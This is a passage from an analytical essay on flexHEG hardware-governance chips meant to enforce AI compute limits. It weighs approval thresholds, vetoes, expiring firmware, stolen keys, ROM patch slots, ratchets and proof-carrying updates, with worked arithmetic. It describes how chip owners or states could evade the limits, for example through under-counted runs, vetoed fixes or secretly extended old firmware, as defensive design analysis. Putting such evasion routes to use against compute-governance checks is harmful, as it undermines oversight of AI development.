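Apple's chips are a slightly better sample because we can count the ones that didn't fail as well as the ones that did. All nine generations of main iPhone chips from the A5 to the A13 now have a published boot-ROM exploit. Only two flaws account for all nine, and one of them persisted through seven generations. Neither exploit works on the A14 and later chips, but usbliter8 appeared almost eight years after the first A12 phone went on sale, and the A14 will not reach that age until mid-2028.

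The bias also runs the other way, because some people who find a flaw keep it secret. Trail of Bits wrote that it would not be surprising if Cellebrite, another firm that extracts data from phones, had used the checkm8 flaw before it became public. A boot-ROM exploit can be worth a lot of money. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a judge had ordered the exploit offline in a lawsuit accusing a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Elcomsoft had already published its own modified version on 15 July. A government that found a flaw in a chip enforcing an arms agreement would have even more reason to keep it secret than a company with a product to sell.

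A flaw published after eight years may have been discovered privately much earlier. The long delays therefore don't show that permanent logic is safe for AI chips, even though many of the chips will have left the leading data centres within eight years. The Tegra flaw became public about a year after the Switch went on sale, and several groups had found it by then.

AI is likely to shorten the search for flaws. *Mjolnir* (2026) presents AI agents that look for flaws in boot firmware and the hardware designs beneath it, then try to reproduce them. For a ROM, the search before manufacture matters most, because any flaw found later will last as long as the chip.

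## Who signs a fix: approval thresholds, vetoes and deadlines

Approvers can fix a flaw in rewritable firmware but not one in a boot ROM. In flexHEG, they have to agree on the fix and sign it before the old firmware expires. Premise 6 of the paradox is that the more approvers use their power, the looser the limits on it become. Nobody has run a scheme like flexHEG, so there is no record to test this against. A few calculations still show why frequent fixes would tempt approvers to loosen the limits, though flexHEG's designers give reasons why some approvers would refuse.

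### From a signed patch to a running chip

Suppose five governments are the approvers, and the threshold checker has the bug described earlier, where it keeps the lower of two counts for the same chip. Version 5 of the firmware corrects this. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, it would reach the chips in four steps:

1. Each approver reviews version 5 and signs its hash with a private key.
2. Somebody brings the file and the signatures to the data centre. Any route will do, so the chips need no internet connection.
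3. Each chip counts the valid signatures from different approvers and installs the file if it finds at least *k* out of a possible *n*.
4. The approvers' next licence names version 5 as the oldest version allowed. A chip that receives this licence while still on version 4 stops working, and so does a chip whose last licence has run out.

An owner can put off installing version 5 until the current licence runs out, which could take three months. Shorter licences reduce the wait but give operators more work. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out.

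Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold for changing a single number, which would let approvers compensate for a fault before the repair is approved. If the engine counts only half the work and three signatures are enough to change the ceiling, three approvers can halve the ceiling tomorrow while the repair waits for two more signatures.

An update can also change the list of approvers and *k*. If four of five signatures are enough for everything, four approvers can remove the fifth and lower *k* to three. Three of them can later remove the fourth. Davidad wants a separate quorum for changing the quorum, and updates that permanently rule out some future policies. That would prevent this, as long as an ordinary engine fix could not also replace the signature checker.

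### Five approvers and 39 fixes

Suppose each of *n* approvers signs a genuine fix in time with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them sign is:

P = Σ (for *i* from *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approvers out of *n*. With five approvers, *k* = 4 and *p* = 0.9, the formula gives 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.92. The same formula gives the risk of abuse if *p* is instead the probability that each approver would back an abusive update, here 0.1.

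| Signatures needed | One fix passes in time | Both of the threshold checker's fixes do | All 39 of the general engine's fixes do | An abusive update passes, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.59 | 0.35 | About 0.000000001 | 0.00001 |
| Four | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.009 |

Designers who expect 39 fixes in five years therefore have a strong reason to require only three of the five signatures. An abusive update is then about 860 times as likely to pass as it would be if all five had to sign. Designers who expect two fixes can require four signatures. The threshold checker is more likely to get all its fixes in time with four signatures than the general engine is with three, and each attempt at abuse is about a nineteenth as likely to succeed with four as with three.

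Each fix is also an opportunity to slip in an abusive change. If somebody tried this with all 39 updates, the chance that at least one abusive change got through would be about 28% with three signatures, 2% with four and 0.04% with five.

Both probabilities are invented, and approvers could raise the first by hiring more reviewers, but they would need many. For a 90% chance that all 39 fixes pass in time with all five approvers signing, each approver could be late with only about one fix in 1,850. For the threshold checker's two fixes, each could be late with about one in 95. Combining fixes into 20 quarterly updates helps less than lowering the threshold. With four signatures required, it raises the chance that every fix passes in time from 0.04 to 0.18.

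### What a deadline adds

In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose, firmware expires, so the approvers have to sign something by every deadline, even when there is no bug. A late signature can still be used, so if the old firmware stayed valid, a delay would only leave a flaw open for longer.

The next table assumes that they issue a new version each time and that each approver still has a 0.9 chance of signing by the deadline. The second column shows how much work the fleet of 100,000 chips described earlier could do on a broken version before that version expired.

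| Lifetime | Work before expiry | Deadlines in five years | Missed if all five must sign | Missed if four must | Missed if three must |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 20 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| One month | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 25 | 4.9 | 0.5 |

A one-month lifetime limits a cheat to roughly one run at the 10²⁶ ceiling, but it triples the number of times a slow approver could shut down everyone's chips.

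Davidad's ten-minute emergency updates would leave even less time for review. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read about 17 lines. Approvers would have to write and sign emergency policies in advance, or let a small group act alone and review its decision afterwards. The second choice would be the clearest case of premise 6, since the update would be faster and have fewer signers and less scrutiny.

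### When approvers fail together

All these figures assume that the approvers act independently, and they probably would not.

The approvers' delays may have a common cause. Suppose all five wait for the same laboratory to test each fix, and are late only when the laboratory is late. Each fix then has a 0.9 chance of passing in time whatever the threshold, so lowering the threshold would not help. The chance that all 39 fixes pass in time is 0.02.

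A common cause mostly weakens the protection that strict thresholds give against abuse. Suppose that in one attempt in a hundred, something makes all five approvers sign, such as pressure from an ally or a break-in at a supplier they all use. The risk per attempt becomes about 0.010 if all five must sign and 0.018 if three must. Requiring every signature then reduces the risk less than twofold, compared with 860-fold without the common cause.

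Common causes of this kind do occur. In October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), the exchange's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote, and nobody stole its keys. Binance traced the break-in to a months-long campaign in which a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach its wallet engineers' devices (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026).

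Those wallets signed payments automatically, without people voting. Five governments would be harder to fool, but one team of engineers might send them all the file to sign. Zorz (2026) reported in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* that an attacker got into one vendor's update system that autumn and sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 customers' servers. Approvers could reduce this risk if each compiled the published source code separately and checked that the result matched the file.

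### What a veto is worth

If all five approvers must sign, any one of them can block a fix. Aarne and Petrie worry mainly about a state that secretly finds a flaw, uses it to free its own chips and then refuses to sign (see premise 3). Expiry makes this worse, because the state can refuse every new update on any pretext and wait for its rivals' chips to lock down while its own keep running.

Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of when cheating would pay. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Winning the race is worth *U*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *d*, and the first state to cheat wins with probability *w*, provided there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if:

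*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

With their example values, *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *w* is below about 0.74. If a secret flaw, together with a veto over the fix, raised *w* to 0.9, the left side would be 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, and cheating would be the better choice. The state would then keep the agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 26%. These inputs are guesses, and Aarne and Petrie note that the answer is very sensitive to *U*.

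Vetoing a fix helps a state most while no other state knows about the flaw. Once another approver has found the flaw and written a fix, the other states also know how to exploit it. They might then free their own chips from the rules, which would restore the balance between the states but end the agreement.

Taking vetoes away is politically difficult. A state has a veto only if it holds more than *n* − *k* of the votes. If it has no veto, the others could agree on rules aimed at its chips, so Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to bargain for one. Suppose three large states have two votes each, a bloc of small states has one, and an update needs six of the seven votes. Each large state then has a veto, and the bloc doesn't. The rule is formally a supermajority, but a fix passes in time only if all three large states sign in time, which has a probability of 0.73.

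The best argument against premise 6 is that the states whose vetoes slow down fixes would have to agree to give up those vetoes. If they refuse, the pressure for faster fixes will fall on limits that are easier to change, such as the lower threshold for revising a number or the time allowed for review.

Aarne and Petrie also mention the opposite approach of accepting the veto as legitimate. Advanced AI could affect everyone, so perhaps its development should stop whenever a major party objects. They think this would be easier if the veto covered only chips used for research, while chips that run finished models could fall back on a baseline ruleset.

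### Keeping old firmware alive

Aarne and Petrie propose to address the hostage problem by letting some of the approvers extend the life of the current firmware when they can't all agree on a new version. An extension might need one signature or a majority. No single approver could then shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign.

If the dispute is about a fix, though, the chips keep running with the flaw during the extension, and the state that blocked the fix can keep exploiting it.

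Extensions also make a new kind of cheating possible. Suppose all five approvers sign version 5, which has stricter rules, and one signature is enough for an extension. One of the five could secretly extend version 4 and keep it running in some of its data centres. Those chips would have no way of knowing that version 5 existed. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies:

- *Ask for more signatures on an extension.* With five approvers and *e* signatures needed, any *e* of them can extend old firmware in secret, and any 6 − *e* can block an extension by refusing. Making one harder makes the other easier. With three approvers and two signatures, any two can hold out together and make demands of the third.
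- *Have chips attest to their version.* Rollback protection would keep a chip that had moved to version 5 from going back. But a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and so could not report, when in fact it had moved them to a secret data centre.
- *Keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor.* The processor would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

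The last remedy would also meet a need that Petrie and Aarne identify. A signature proves that an approver signed something, but proving that the approver did not sign something would take evidence from every device that holds its key. But the safeguard would run on the same kind of processor it is meant to protect, so a state that had found a flaw in the guarantee processor might be able to exploit that flaw in the processor holding its own key.

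### A flaw in the signature check itself

Thresholds matter only if chips can tell a real signature from a forged one. AMD's processors could not. In September 2024 a team at Google told the company about a flaw, which it named EntrySign, in the way its Zen processors check updates to their microcode. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post to a security mailing list, quotes the team's explanation:

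1. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the public key it will use to check the update, and compares it with the fingerprint of AMD's real key. It also fingerprints the update's contents.
2. For these fingerprints AMD used CMAC, a function that people who share a secret key use to confirm that nobody has altered a message. CMAC is not a hash function. Anyone who knows the secret key can build a different input with the same fingerprint.
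3. Every chip has to contain the secret key, so an attacker needs to extract it from only one.
4. The key turned out to be an example printed in a US government standard. AMD had reused it up to at least the fourth Zen generation.
5. The team made new public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's, so the chips accepted updates that AMD had never signed.

As a demonstration, the team made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Nspace and spq (2025) extended the attack to the fifth generation in *EntrySign*, a talk on the discovery.

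Requiring five signatures would not have helped if the chip had checked them all this way, because the team could have forged five as easily as one. Petrie and Aarne's outline of the checker uses SHA-256, a proper hash function, so it would not have this flaw. But AMD's mistake was in the design, so a proof that the code matched the design would have succeeded despite it. Petrie and Aarne's checker is also under twenty lines only because the count leaves out the cryptographic library, where a mistake like AMD's would be.

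AMD stressed that an attacker needs administrator privileges on the machine, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. That requirement doesn't stop someone who owns the chip and wants to escape a rule.

The repair gave the chips a new hash function, which a separate security processor has to install before the main processor can load any microcode. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix needs new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Machines without that firmware cannot verify updates in the new format, and the last updates they can load date from October 2025. An owner who missed one fix to the checker therefore misses every later microcode fix. A flexHEG chip that missed such a fix would have no valid update to install when it reached its expiry date.

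### Fixes that the public cannot read

Google and AMD handled EntrySign privately, and Solar Designer reproduces Google's timeline:

| Date | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reported the flaw to AMD | 0 |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD gave its customers a fix, under embargo | 83 |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google announced the flaw | 131 |
| 5 March 2025 | Google published the details | 161 |

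Google wanted secrecy so that cloud customers, who relied on these processors to keep their data from the cloud company, would have time to install the fix. But the secrecy also kept out reviewers. On 21 January the computer maker Asus accidentally listed the patch on a public web page. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers credited with finding the flaw, wrote the next day that "this is the first time I've been allowed to see the patch". When asked, he was not yet sure whether an attacker could get round the fix by going back to older microcode.

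Distributors often know even less. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-36347* states that the company, which packages Linux for businesses, has little or no visibility into chipmakers' firmware and in most cases only passes it on.

FlexHEG would have more trouble keeping fixes secret than AMD did, because it relies on open code. If approvers publish a fix at once, every owner can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and exploit it until the old version expires. If they keep the fix's code secret, they are asking owners to install something that outsiders can't check. The approvers also have to see the fix to sign it, so five governments, any of which might cheat, would learn how to break the chips from an emergency patch.

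The number of fixes also affects scrutiny. Customers had EntrySign's fix for 78 days before outsiders could read a full explanation. If every fix went without a full explanation for that long, the general rule engine would have an average of 1.7 such fixes at any moment in its five years, and the threshold checker would have one about 9% of the time. Not every bug needs that much secrecy, but a flaw that lets owners escape the rules probably would. This supports premise 6 more directly than the arithmetic of signatures does, because scrutiny would fall even if every approver kept a veto.

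### Stolen keys

Attackers can also steal the keys. On 20 October 2026 Mozilla and Google confirmed that someone had obtained eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Six of the keys could create these certificates, and the other two were for certificates used to authenticate software. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reported that a researcher proved the keys were compromised by signing the same message with all eight. Nobody has explained how or when the keys got out, or whether anyone else has them.

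Google's Chrome team received the report at 18:05 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the six website keys by 19:45. Mozilla blocked them in Firefox in just under three hours. Each organisation could act alone, using a list that can only withdraw trust. The developers of the programming language Go also blocked the keys, without telling users whose they were.

A theft from one flexHEG approver would do less damage, since the thief would still need other approvers' signatures. If each of the other four would sign an abusive update with probability 0.1, a thief with one key succeeds with probability 0.0001 when all five must sign, 0.004 when four must, and 0.05 when three must. That is six to ten times the risk without a theft. But if a single signature can extend old firmware, one stolen key could keep a flawed version running indefinitely. The eMudhra keys also belonged to branches in the Netherlands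 and the United States, yet one person ended up with all of them, so the risks to five keys may not be independent.

An approver might not admit that its signing key was stolen, and a government would have even more reason than a company to keep quiet. After a break-in at MSI, a motherboard maker, a blackmail gang claimed to have the company's firmware signing keys. Sophos' *Attention gamers motherboard maker MSI admits to breach issues rogue firmware alert* reported that MSI neither confirmed nor denied what was stolen.

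Once the approvers know that a key has been stolen, they can sign an update that replaces it, if the chips allow this. Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, did not have this option in October 2026, after someone stole the key that its devices use to prove they are genuine. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), the factory writes this key into memory that can be written only once, so Keystone will destroy 18,835 unsold devices. Approvers' public keys would be just as permanent if they were stored in mask ROM.

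Losing a key can be worse than having it copied. If all five approvers must sign and one loses the only copy of its key, in a fire or a coup, nobody can ever authorise another update, including one to remove that approver from the list.

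## Designs between fixed and freely patchable logic

Approval rules determine who can authorise an update, but they don't limit what an authorised update can do. Several designs try to add that limit while keeping some way to fix flaws, most of them by making one of the paradox's premises false.

### One flaw to test them all

Suppose every design has the same flaw. The threshold checker is supposed to stop a long message if the chip does more work than the counter's allowance covers. In month 18 of a five-year service life, it becomes public that the stop never triggers for messages above a certain size. An owner who packs the work into such messages can do a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP while the chips report only 10²⁶, the ceiling.

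On the fleet of 100,000 chips used earlier, the hidden run takes 116 days. If nobody fixes the flaw, the fleet has time for eleven such runs before its five years are up. In the ordinary flexHEG design, approvers sign a corrected version 6, and version 5 stops working when its last licence runs out, up to three months later. An alternative design has to handle the flaw about as well while leaving the approvers with less power.

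### A fixed checker under a replaceable engine

The commonest compromise puts a small checker in mask ROM and everything else in replaceable firmware. Caliptra, an open-source security block that Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to using in data-centre chips, works like this. It does not enforce rules about AI. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, and its job is to check and report what firmware a chip is running. In the specification by CHIPS Alliance (2024), the ROM does the following before it runs any firmware:

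1. It hashes the manufacturer's list of public keys and compares the result with a hash stored in fuses.
2. It confirms that no fuse marks the key in use as revoked.
3. It verifies two signatures on the firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the chip's owner.
4. It hashes the firmware itself and compares that with the signed hash.
5. It compares the firmware's version number with a counter in fuses.

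None of these steps depends on what the firmware does, so the permanent code stays small however rich the rules become. The same ROM could support a licence check or a general rule engine of 200,000 lines.

That alone does not undermine premises 4 and 5, because the approvers can still replace the whole engine. But it blocks one of the ways limits loosen under premise 6. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change how many signatures later updates need. If that number were stored in ROM, no update could lower it.

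The drawback is that the list of approvers is fixed too. Caliptra reduces this problem by using fuses to authenticate up to four of the manufacturer's keys of one type, any of which can be revoked later by blowing another fuse. Five governments could each hold spare keys in the same way, but a sixth could not join without new chips.

This design handles the year-two flaw exactly as well as ordinary flexHEG does. Version 6 has valid signatures, so the checker accepts it. A flaw in the checker, though, would be permanent, as flaws in Apple's and Nvidia's boot ROMs were.

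The fixed part could also limit how much a faulty engine can let through. Petrie and colleagues discuss, for another purpose, a check that a group of linked chips is small and has little bandwidth to the outside. A permanent cap of 10,000 linked chips would also slow down a cheat. The hidden run would take more than three years under the cap, so approvers could repair the engine without hurrying. Premise 3, that someone must fix a known flaw while the chips are in service, would then be false, or the fix would at least be much less urgent. But an honest run at the 10²⁶ ceiling would take 289 days instead of 29, which few developers would accept.

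### Patch slots in ROM

Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip with the unpatchable USB flaw, does have a way to patch its ROM. Switchbrew, a wiki run by people who study the Nintendo Switch, documents how it works. Some of the chip's one-time fuses store patches, which the boot ROM loads at startup into hardware between the processor and the ROM. When the processor fetches an instruction from a patched address, this hardware returns a different one.

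Each 32-bit patch entry contains an address and a two-byte replacement, which is enough for one short instruction. For a longer repair, the replacement is a jump to extra code that is also stored in the fuses.

The fix for the USB flaw was small. The ROM had used a two-byte length field without checking it, so the device at the other end of the cable could request up to 65,535 bytes. The patch clears the upper byte of that field, which limits the request to 255 bytes. It replaced an earlier patch, also to the USB code.

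Slots like these are a counterexample to premise 4, that fixing a flaw takes the power to replace the enforcing logic. Whoever controls them can edit only a few instructions. But changing a rule, such as by raising a ceiling or doubling a count, can take very few bytes, so the slots limit the size of a change much better than they limit its effect.

A patch can also raise the limit on how many patches a chip can load. According to Switchbrew, the first patch on a later version of the Tegra X1 does this by changing the code that loads patches.

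The year-two flaw might well fit in a slot, since the repair is to one faulty check. But the Tegra's slots were open only in the factory, so the fix would reach new chips and not the 100,000 already in service. Designers could leave some slots open and have the ROM require the approvers' signatures before burning them. That would work for a threshold checker, which needs about two fixes in five years at the slower rate of discovery. A general rule engine that needs 39 would probably run out of slots. The slots also make the permanent part more complicated, and NXP's ROM-patching controller had a security flaw of its own.

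### Counters that run out

Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up, so a simple way to limit updates might be to fix how many times the approvers can raise it.

Such a counter is awkward to build from fuses because each bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In ordinary binary, going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean resetting two bits. Caliptra therefore burns one more fuse for each step. Its specification sets aside 128 fuses for the firmware's version number, requires each counter to reach at least 64, and describes the feature as "expected to be used sparingly". NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* lists 128 steps for one start-up component on its Jetson Orin boards.

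These counters do not limit the number of updates, though. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* explains that each release has its own version number and, separately, a minimum version for the chip to enforce from then on. A chip might run version 10 with a minimum of 7, and its owner could still go back to versions 7, 8 or 9. Only raising the minimum uses up fuses, so a manufacturer can keep sending updates after the counter is full but can no longer raise the minimum to bar old ones.

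To make the counter a real limit, the chip would have to burn a step for every update and refuse all updates once the steps ran out. That denies premise 6, since every use of the power would leave less of it. With 64 steps and one fix per step, the three example engines would fare very differently:

- The licence check and the threshold checker would hardly touch the budget, with at most four fixes between them at the faster rate of discovery.
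- The general rule engine would need 39 fixes at the slower rate, which fits.
- At the faster rate, it would need 78. The steps would run out after about 3.4 years, and people would go on to find about 14 more flaws that nobody could repair.

Firmware that expires every month uses even more steps, because it needs 60 updates in five years whether or not anyone finds a bug. That leaves four steps for emergencies.

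Approvers could stretch the budget by putting many changes into each update. Reviewers would then have more code to read at once, so the cap could weaken scrutiny. The cap also doesn't restrict what an update contains, so a single update could add an abusive rule.

Under a cap, version 6 still closes the year-two flaw, and doing so uses one step. In Caliptra, a release that raises the minimum version too far cannot be undone, and the only way out is a new release numbered at least that high. If a single release could jump to step 64, one mistake or hostile update would use up every step, so the ROM should allow only one step at a time. Caliptra also has a fuse, meant for development devices, that turns off the version check. CHIPS Alliance warns manufacturers never to set it on chips they sell. An owner who found a way to burn that fuse could go back to version 5 and its broken counter.

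### Separate keys for fixes and rule changes

If the problem is that the same power covers both fixes and rule changes, an obvious remedy is to split it. A board of engineers could hold the keys for fixes and sign quickly, while governments held the keys for rule changes and signed slowly. This would work only if premise 5, that whoever can replace the logic can change the rules, were false.

Splitting update authority between separate keys fails because a chip cannot determine an update's purpose. Most bugs are in the engine's code, so the engineers' key would have to cover that code, giving more power to the people under lighter controls.

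However, a chip can distinguish a file of numbers from a file of code, so Petrie and Aarne's partial separation goes the other way round, with the lower threshold for numbers within a set range. They also mention that different kinds of update could need different stakeholders.

In the year-two case, this lets approvers act in the first few days. They don't know how much any particular owner is hiding, but they know the worst case is a factor of four. Three of the five can cut the ceiling to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which limits even a cheating owner to 10²⁶. Honest owners lose three quarters of their allowance until all the signatures for version 6 arrive, and an owner in the middle of a lawful run of 8 × 10²⁵ would have to stop.

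If the lower threshold allows only halving or doubling the ceiling, the ceiling can fall no further than 5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat can still reach 2 × 10²⁶. A wider range makes the emergency measure more useful but lets a few approvers come closer to switching off everyone's chips.

Caliptra requires both the manufacturer's signature, which shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's, which gives permission to install it. That would protect AI companies from an unwanted rule, but an owner who was exploiting the year-two flaw would refuse to sign the fix. If firmware expired, refusing would eventually stop the chips, so the owner's power to refuse would give less protection than it seems to.

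### Public delays and logs

Another approach limits the speed and secrecy of updates. Every update goes into a public log, and chips accept it only after it has been there for a set period, such as 30 days. Owners, journalists and rival governments would have time to read it and object. The parts of premise 6 about faster updates and weaker scrutiny would then not hold.

An offline chip needs some way to verify that 30 days have passed. Petrie and Aarne solve a similar problem for outside data, which their FLOP counter may hold back for months. Either an auditor signs a statement that a hash existed on a certain date, or the chip looks for the hash in the history of a public blockchain. The same evidence could accompany an update.

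The weakness is that publishing a fix reveals the flaw. Version 6 reveals the year-two flaw on the day it appears in the log. An owner who starts cheating that day has the 30-day delay plus whatever time is left on the current licence. With a three-month licence, that is up to 120 days, which is enough for the 116-day hidden run.

Shorter licences would help, and so would logging only the hash of an update at first and publishing the code later, so that the public would know an update existed but not what was in it. An exception for urgent fixes, perhaps requiring every approver's signature to skip the delay, would help most. But serious fixes are the updates that would need it. The threshold checker would need the exception perhaps twice in five years, and people could examine each case afterwards. With a general rule engine, dozens of updates might qualify, and skipping the delay would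 become normal.

So a delay suits rule changes much better than fixes, but a chip can distinguish the two only when the rule change comes as a file of numbers. A 30-day wait before raising a ceiling would do little harm, but the emergency measure described above, lowering the ceiling at once, would have to be exempt.

### What attestation adds

A public log records what approvers have signed, and attestation shows what a chip is running. In Caliptra, the ROM hashes each firmware image as it loads and uses the result to derive the next signing key. If anyone changes the firmware, even by one character, the chip signs its reports with a new key, whose certificate contains the new hash. Every fix therefore changes the identity the chip reports, so no one can update a chip unnoticed if somebody is checking the reports.

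Caliptra can also update its firmware without restarting, which creates a gap. A chip that went from version 4 to version 5 and then to version 6 would report only version 6, although version 5 may have done some damage on the way. Caliptra closes the gap with a running record in a protected register. For each new image with hash *m*, the chip replaces the value *R* in the register with:

*R* ← H(*R* ‖ *m*)

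H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. *R* starts from a known value when the chip powers on, so its final value depends on every image since then and on their order. An inspector gets a list of the images and repeats the calculation. If the result matches the register, the list is complete. The list needs no protection, since any change to it would change the result. In an example from the specification, an inspector uses this method to confirm that a chip has not run a known-bad version since it was switched on.

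The record goes back only to the chip's last restart, so an owner who ran the bad version last week and then restarted the chip would have a clean record. Inspectors would need to collect reports before each restart, or rely on the version counter stored in the chip's fuses, which survives restarts and also appears in the chip's certificates.

Attestation makes targeted abuse harder. If approvers sent a special version to one company's chips, those chips would report a hash that no others did. If the code were open source, outsiders could also compile it and check whether its hash matches the one the chips report. But a new hash shows only that the firmware changed, so reviewers would still have to read the code to learn whether the change was a fix or a new rule.

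Attestation alone does not fix the year-two flaw, but it lets the other parties see which chips still run version 5, so they can stop trusting the FLOP counts from those chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary updates are sufficient if chips only make reports, because each report also shows which guarantees it covers. An owner who declines the fix loses only credibility. Premise 5 matters much less here because no approver can impose anything.

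Treaties that rely on chips to block runs are more exposed. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly delays an update until everyone else has installed it, leaving it the only one able to break the new rules. Attestation would reveal the delay on chips that report. The parties could also install version 6 in stages, with each updating a tenth of its chips and proving it had done so before anyone updated more.

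Fixes also create a practical problem for owners, who may store secrets so that only a chip with a particular firmware identity can open them. When a fix changes that identity, the old secrets stay locked unless the owner has prepared for the change. This is a nuisance with two fixes in five years, but with 39 it would regularly cause outages.

### Rules that move in one direction

A ratchet limits the direction in which rules can change. In the version Aarne and Petrie study, rules can only become more permissive, so owners need not fear a stricter rule later. Premise 5 therefore does not hold for the changes owners fear most.

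They imagine it in a world just after a serious AI accident. Governments agree that the danger is real but disagree about how large it is, so the first chips allow only small workloads, and approvers add exceptions as they learn what is safe. The rules list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Data centres that run finished models would get the new chips first, and research would move to the new chips after a pause.

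A permissive-only ratchet does badly with the year-two flaw because the repair makes the chip stricter, stopping a run that the faulty version allowed. If updates are voluntary, an owner who is using the flaw will decline the repair, which is the drawback that Aarne and Petrie concede.

They do describe a way to put pressure on such owners. Chips used for research could refuse to send advanced models to any chip that does not attest to a recent enough version. If they refused chips on version 5, an owner who kept that version could not receive models trained elsewhere. This would work on a company that rents models from others, but a state that trained its own models on its own 100,000 chips would not need anything from chips with the new version.

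With the opposite ratchet, which only lets rules get tighter, approvers can sign version 6, making the chips stricter and closing the hole. But this ratchet blocks corrections to rules that are too strict. If the engine counted each operation twice, it would stop lawful runs at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chips would have to keep the error for life because correcting the count would loosen the rule. An update that accidentally set the ceiling to zero would permanently disable the whole fleet.

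A tighten-only chip would also become too restrictive over time. The computation used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months, or growing roughly a thousandfold over five years. A ceiling that at first affects only the very largest runs would restrict ordinary ones well before the chips wore out, and nobody could raise it.

Many real fixes tighten a rule in some cases and loosen it in others. The allowance in the FLOP counter, even when it works properly, makes the chip overcount slightly on every long message. If the engineers repaired the year-two flaw by dropping the allowance and recording the exact amount of work, the count would rise for cheats and fall slightly for everyone else. A chip that strictly enforced either kind of ratchet would reject the update.

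A strict ratchet also needs a way to compare two versions. Comparing two numbers takes one line of code. Comparing two versions of an engine would require working out whether the new one allows everything the old one did, and no general method can do that. A chip could enforce a ratchet on policies sent as data, but the only simple ratchet on code is to let owners choose between versions, and that works only for a ratchet toward more permissive rules.

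### A guaranteed floor

A baseline ruleset doesn't restrict the direction of updates, but it limits how bad they can get. When an update expires, the chip falls back to a set of permissions that nobody can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of permission:

- *Small clusters.* A group of chips could run anything as long as it was small and had little bandwidth to the outside. Criminals and terrorists could get hold of that much computing power anyway, so banning it would achieve little.
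- *Approved workloads.* Authorities could sign particular programs as safe for ever, such as a specific model with specific safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that only run finished models might then never need a licence.

Permanent approval is risky because people may discover how to misuse a model long after its release. Petrie and colleagues add that individual states could undermine an international agreement if they could sign their own permissions.

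The floor weakens premise 5, because approvers can still change the rules but cannot push an owner below the baseline. It also makes vetoes less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept losing a vote more easily if the worst outcome were the baseline rather than a disabled data centre, and that the chips might no longer need a separate way to extend old firmware. They still expect major states to reject any arrangement that could lock them out of advanced research indefinitely.

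The floor's level is hard to set. Petrie and Aarne note that a high floor leaves little for the rules to govern, while a very low one is almost the same as having none.

When the year-two flaw is in the engine, a baseline works well. Version 5 expires, and owners who refuse version 6 are limited to clusters too small for the hidden run. Even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 31 years on 256 chips.

A flaw in the baseline is much worse. If the check on outside bandwidth missed one type of traffic, an owner could join 400 clusters of 256 chips into one machine and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days without any engine counting the operations. Any owner could switch to the baseline on purpose by letting the firmware expire. As Petrie and Aarne concede, patching a fallback requires users' cooperation, and users who are exploiting it will not cooperate. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too hard to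 build into early flexHEG chips, though designers might add one later.

Petrie and colleagues also describe *binding commitments*, which need no outside approver. An owner locks its chips to a ruleset for a fixed time, cannot undo the lock early, and can prove this to others. Two rivals could make the same commitment and renew it well before it expired, so that each would have warning if the other meant to stop. Neither could impose a rule on the other. To deal with the year-two flaw, they could require version 6 at the next renewal, but if the commitment ran for six months, a cheat might have time to finish the 116-day run first.

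### Updates that come with a proof

The most ambitious design lets anyone replace the engine as long as the new one provably does the same job. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s to let a computer run programs from strangers. The receiving computer publishes a safety rule, the sender supplies a program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Peter Lee first tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system, and checking a proof took one to three milliseconds.

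On a flexHEG chip, it would work like this:

1. The factory puts a specification in ROM. It might say that the total in a chip's log must include all work that could have influenced any message the chip sends.
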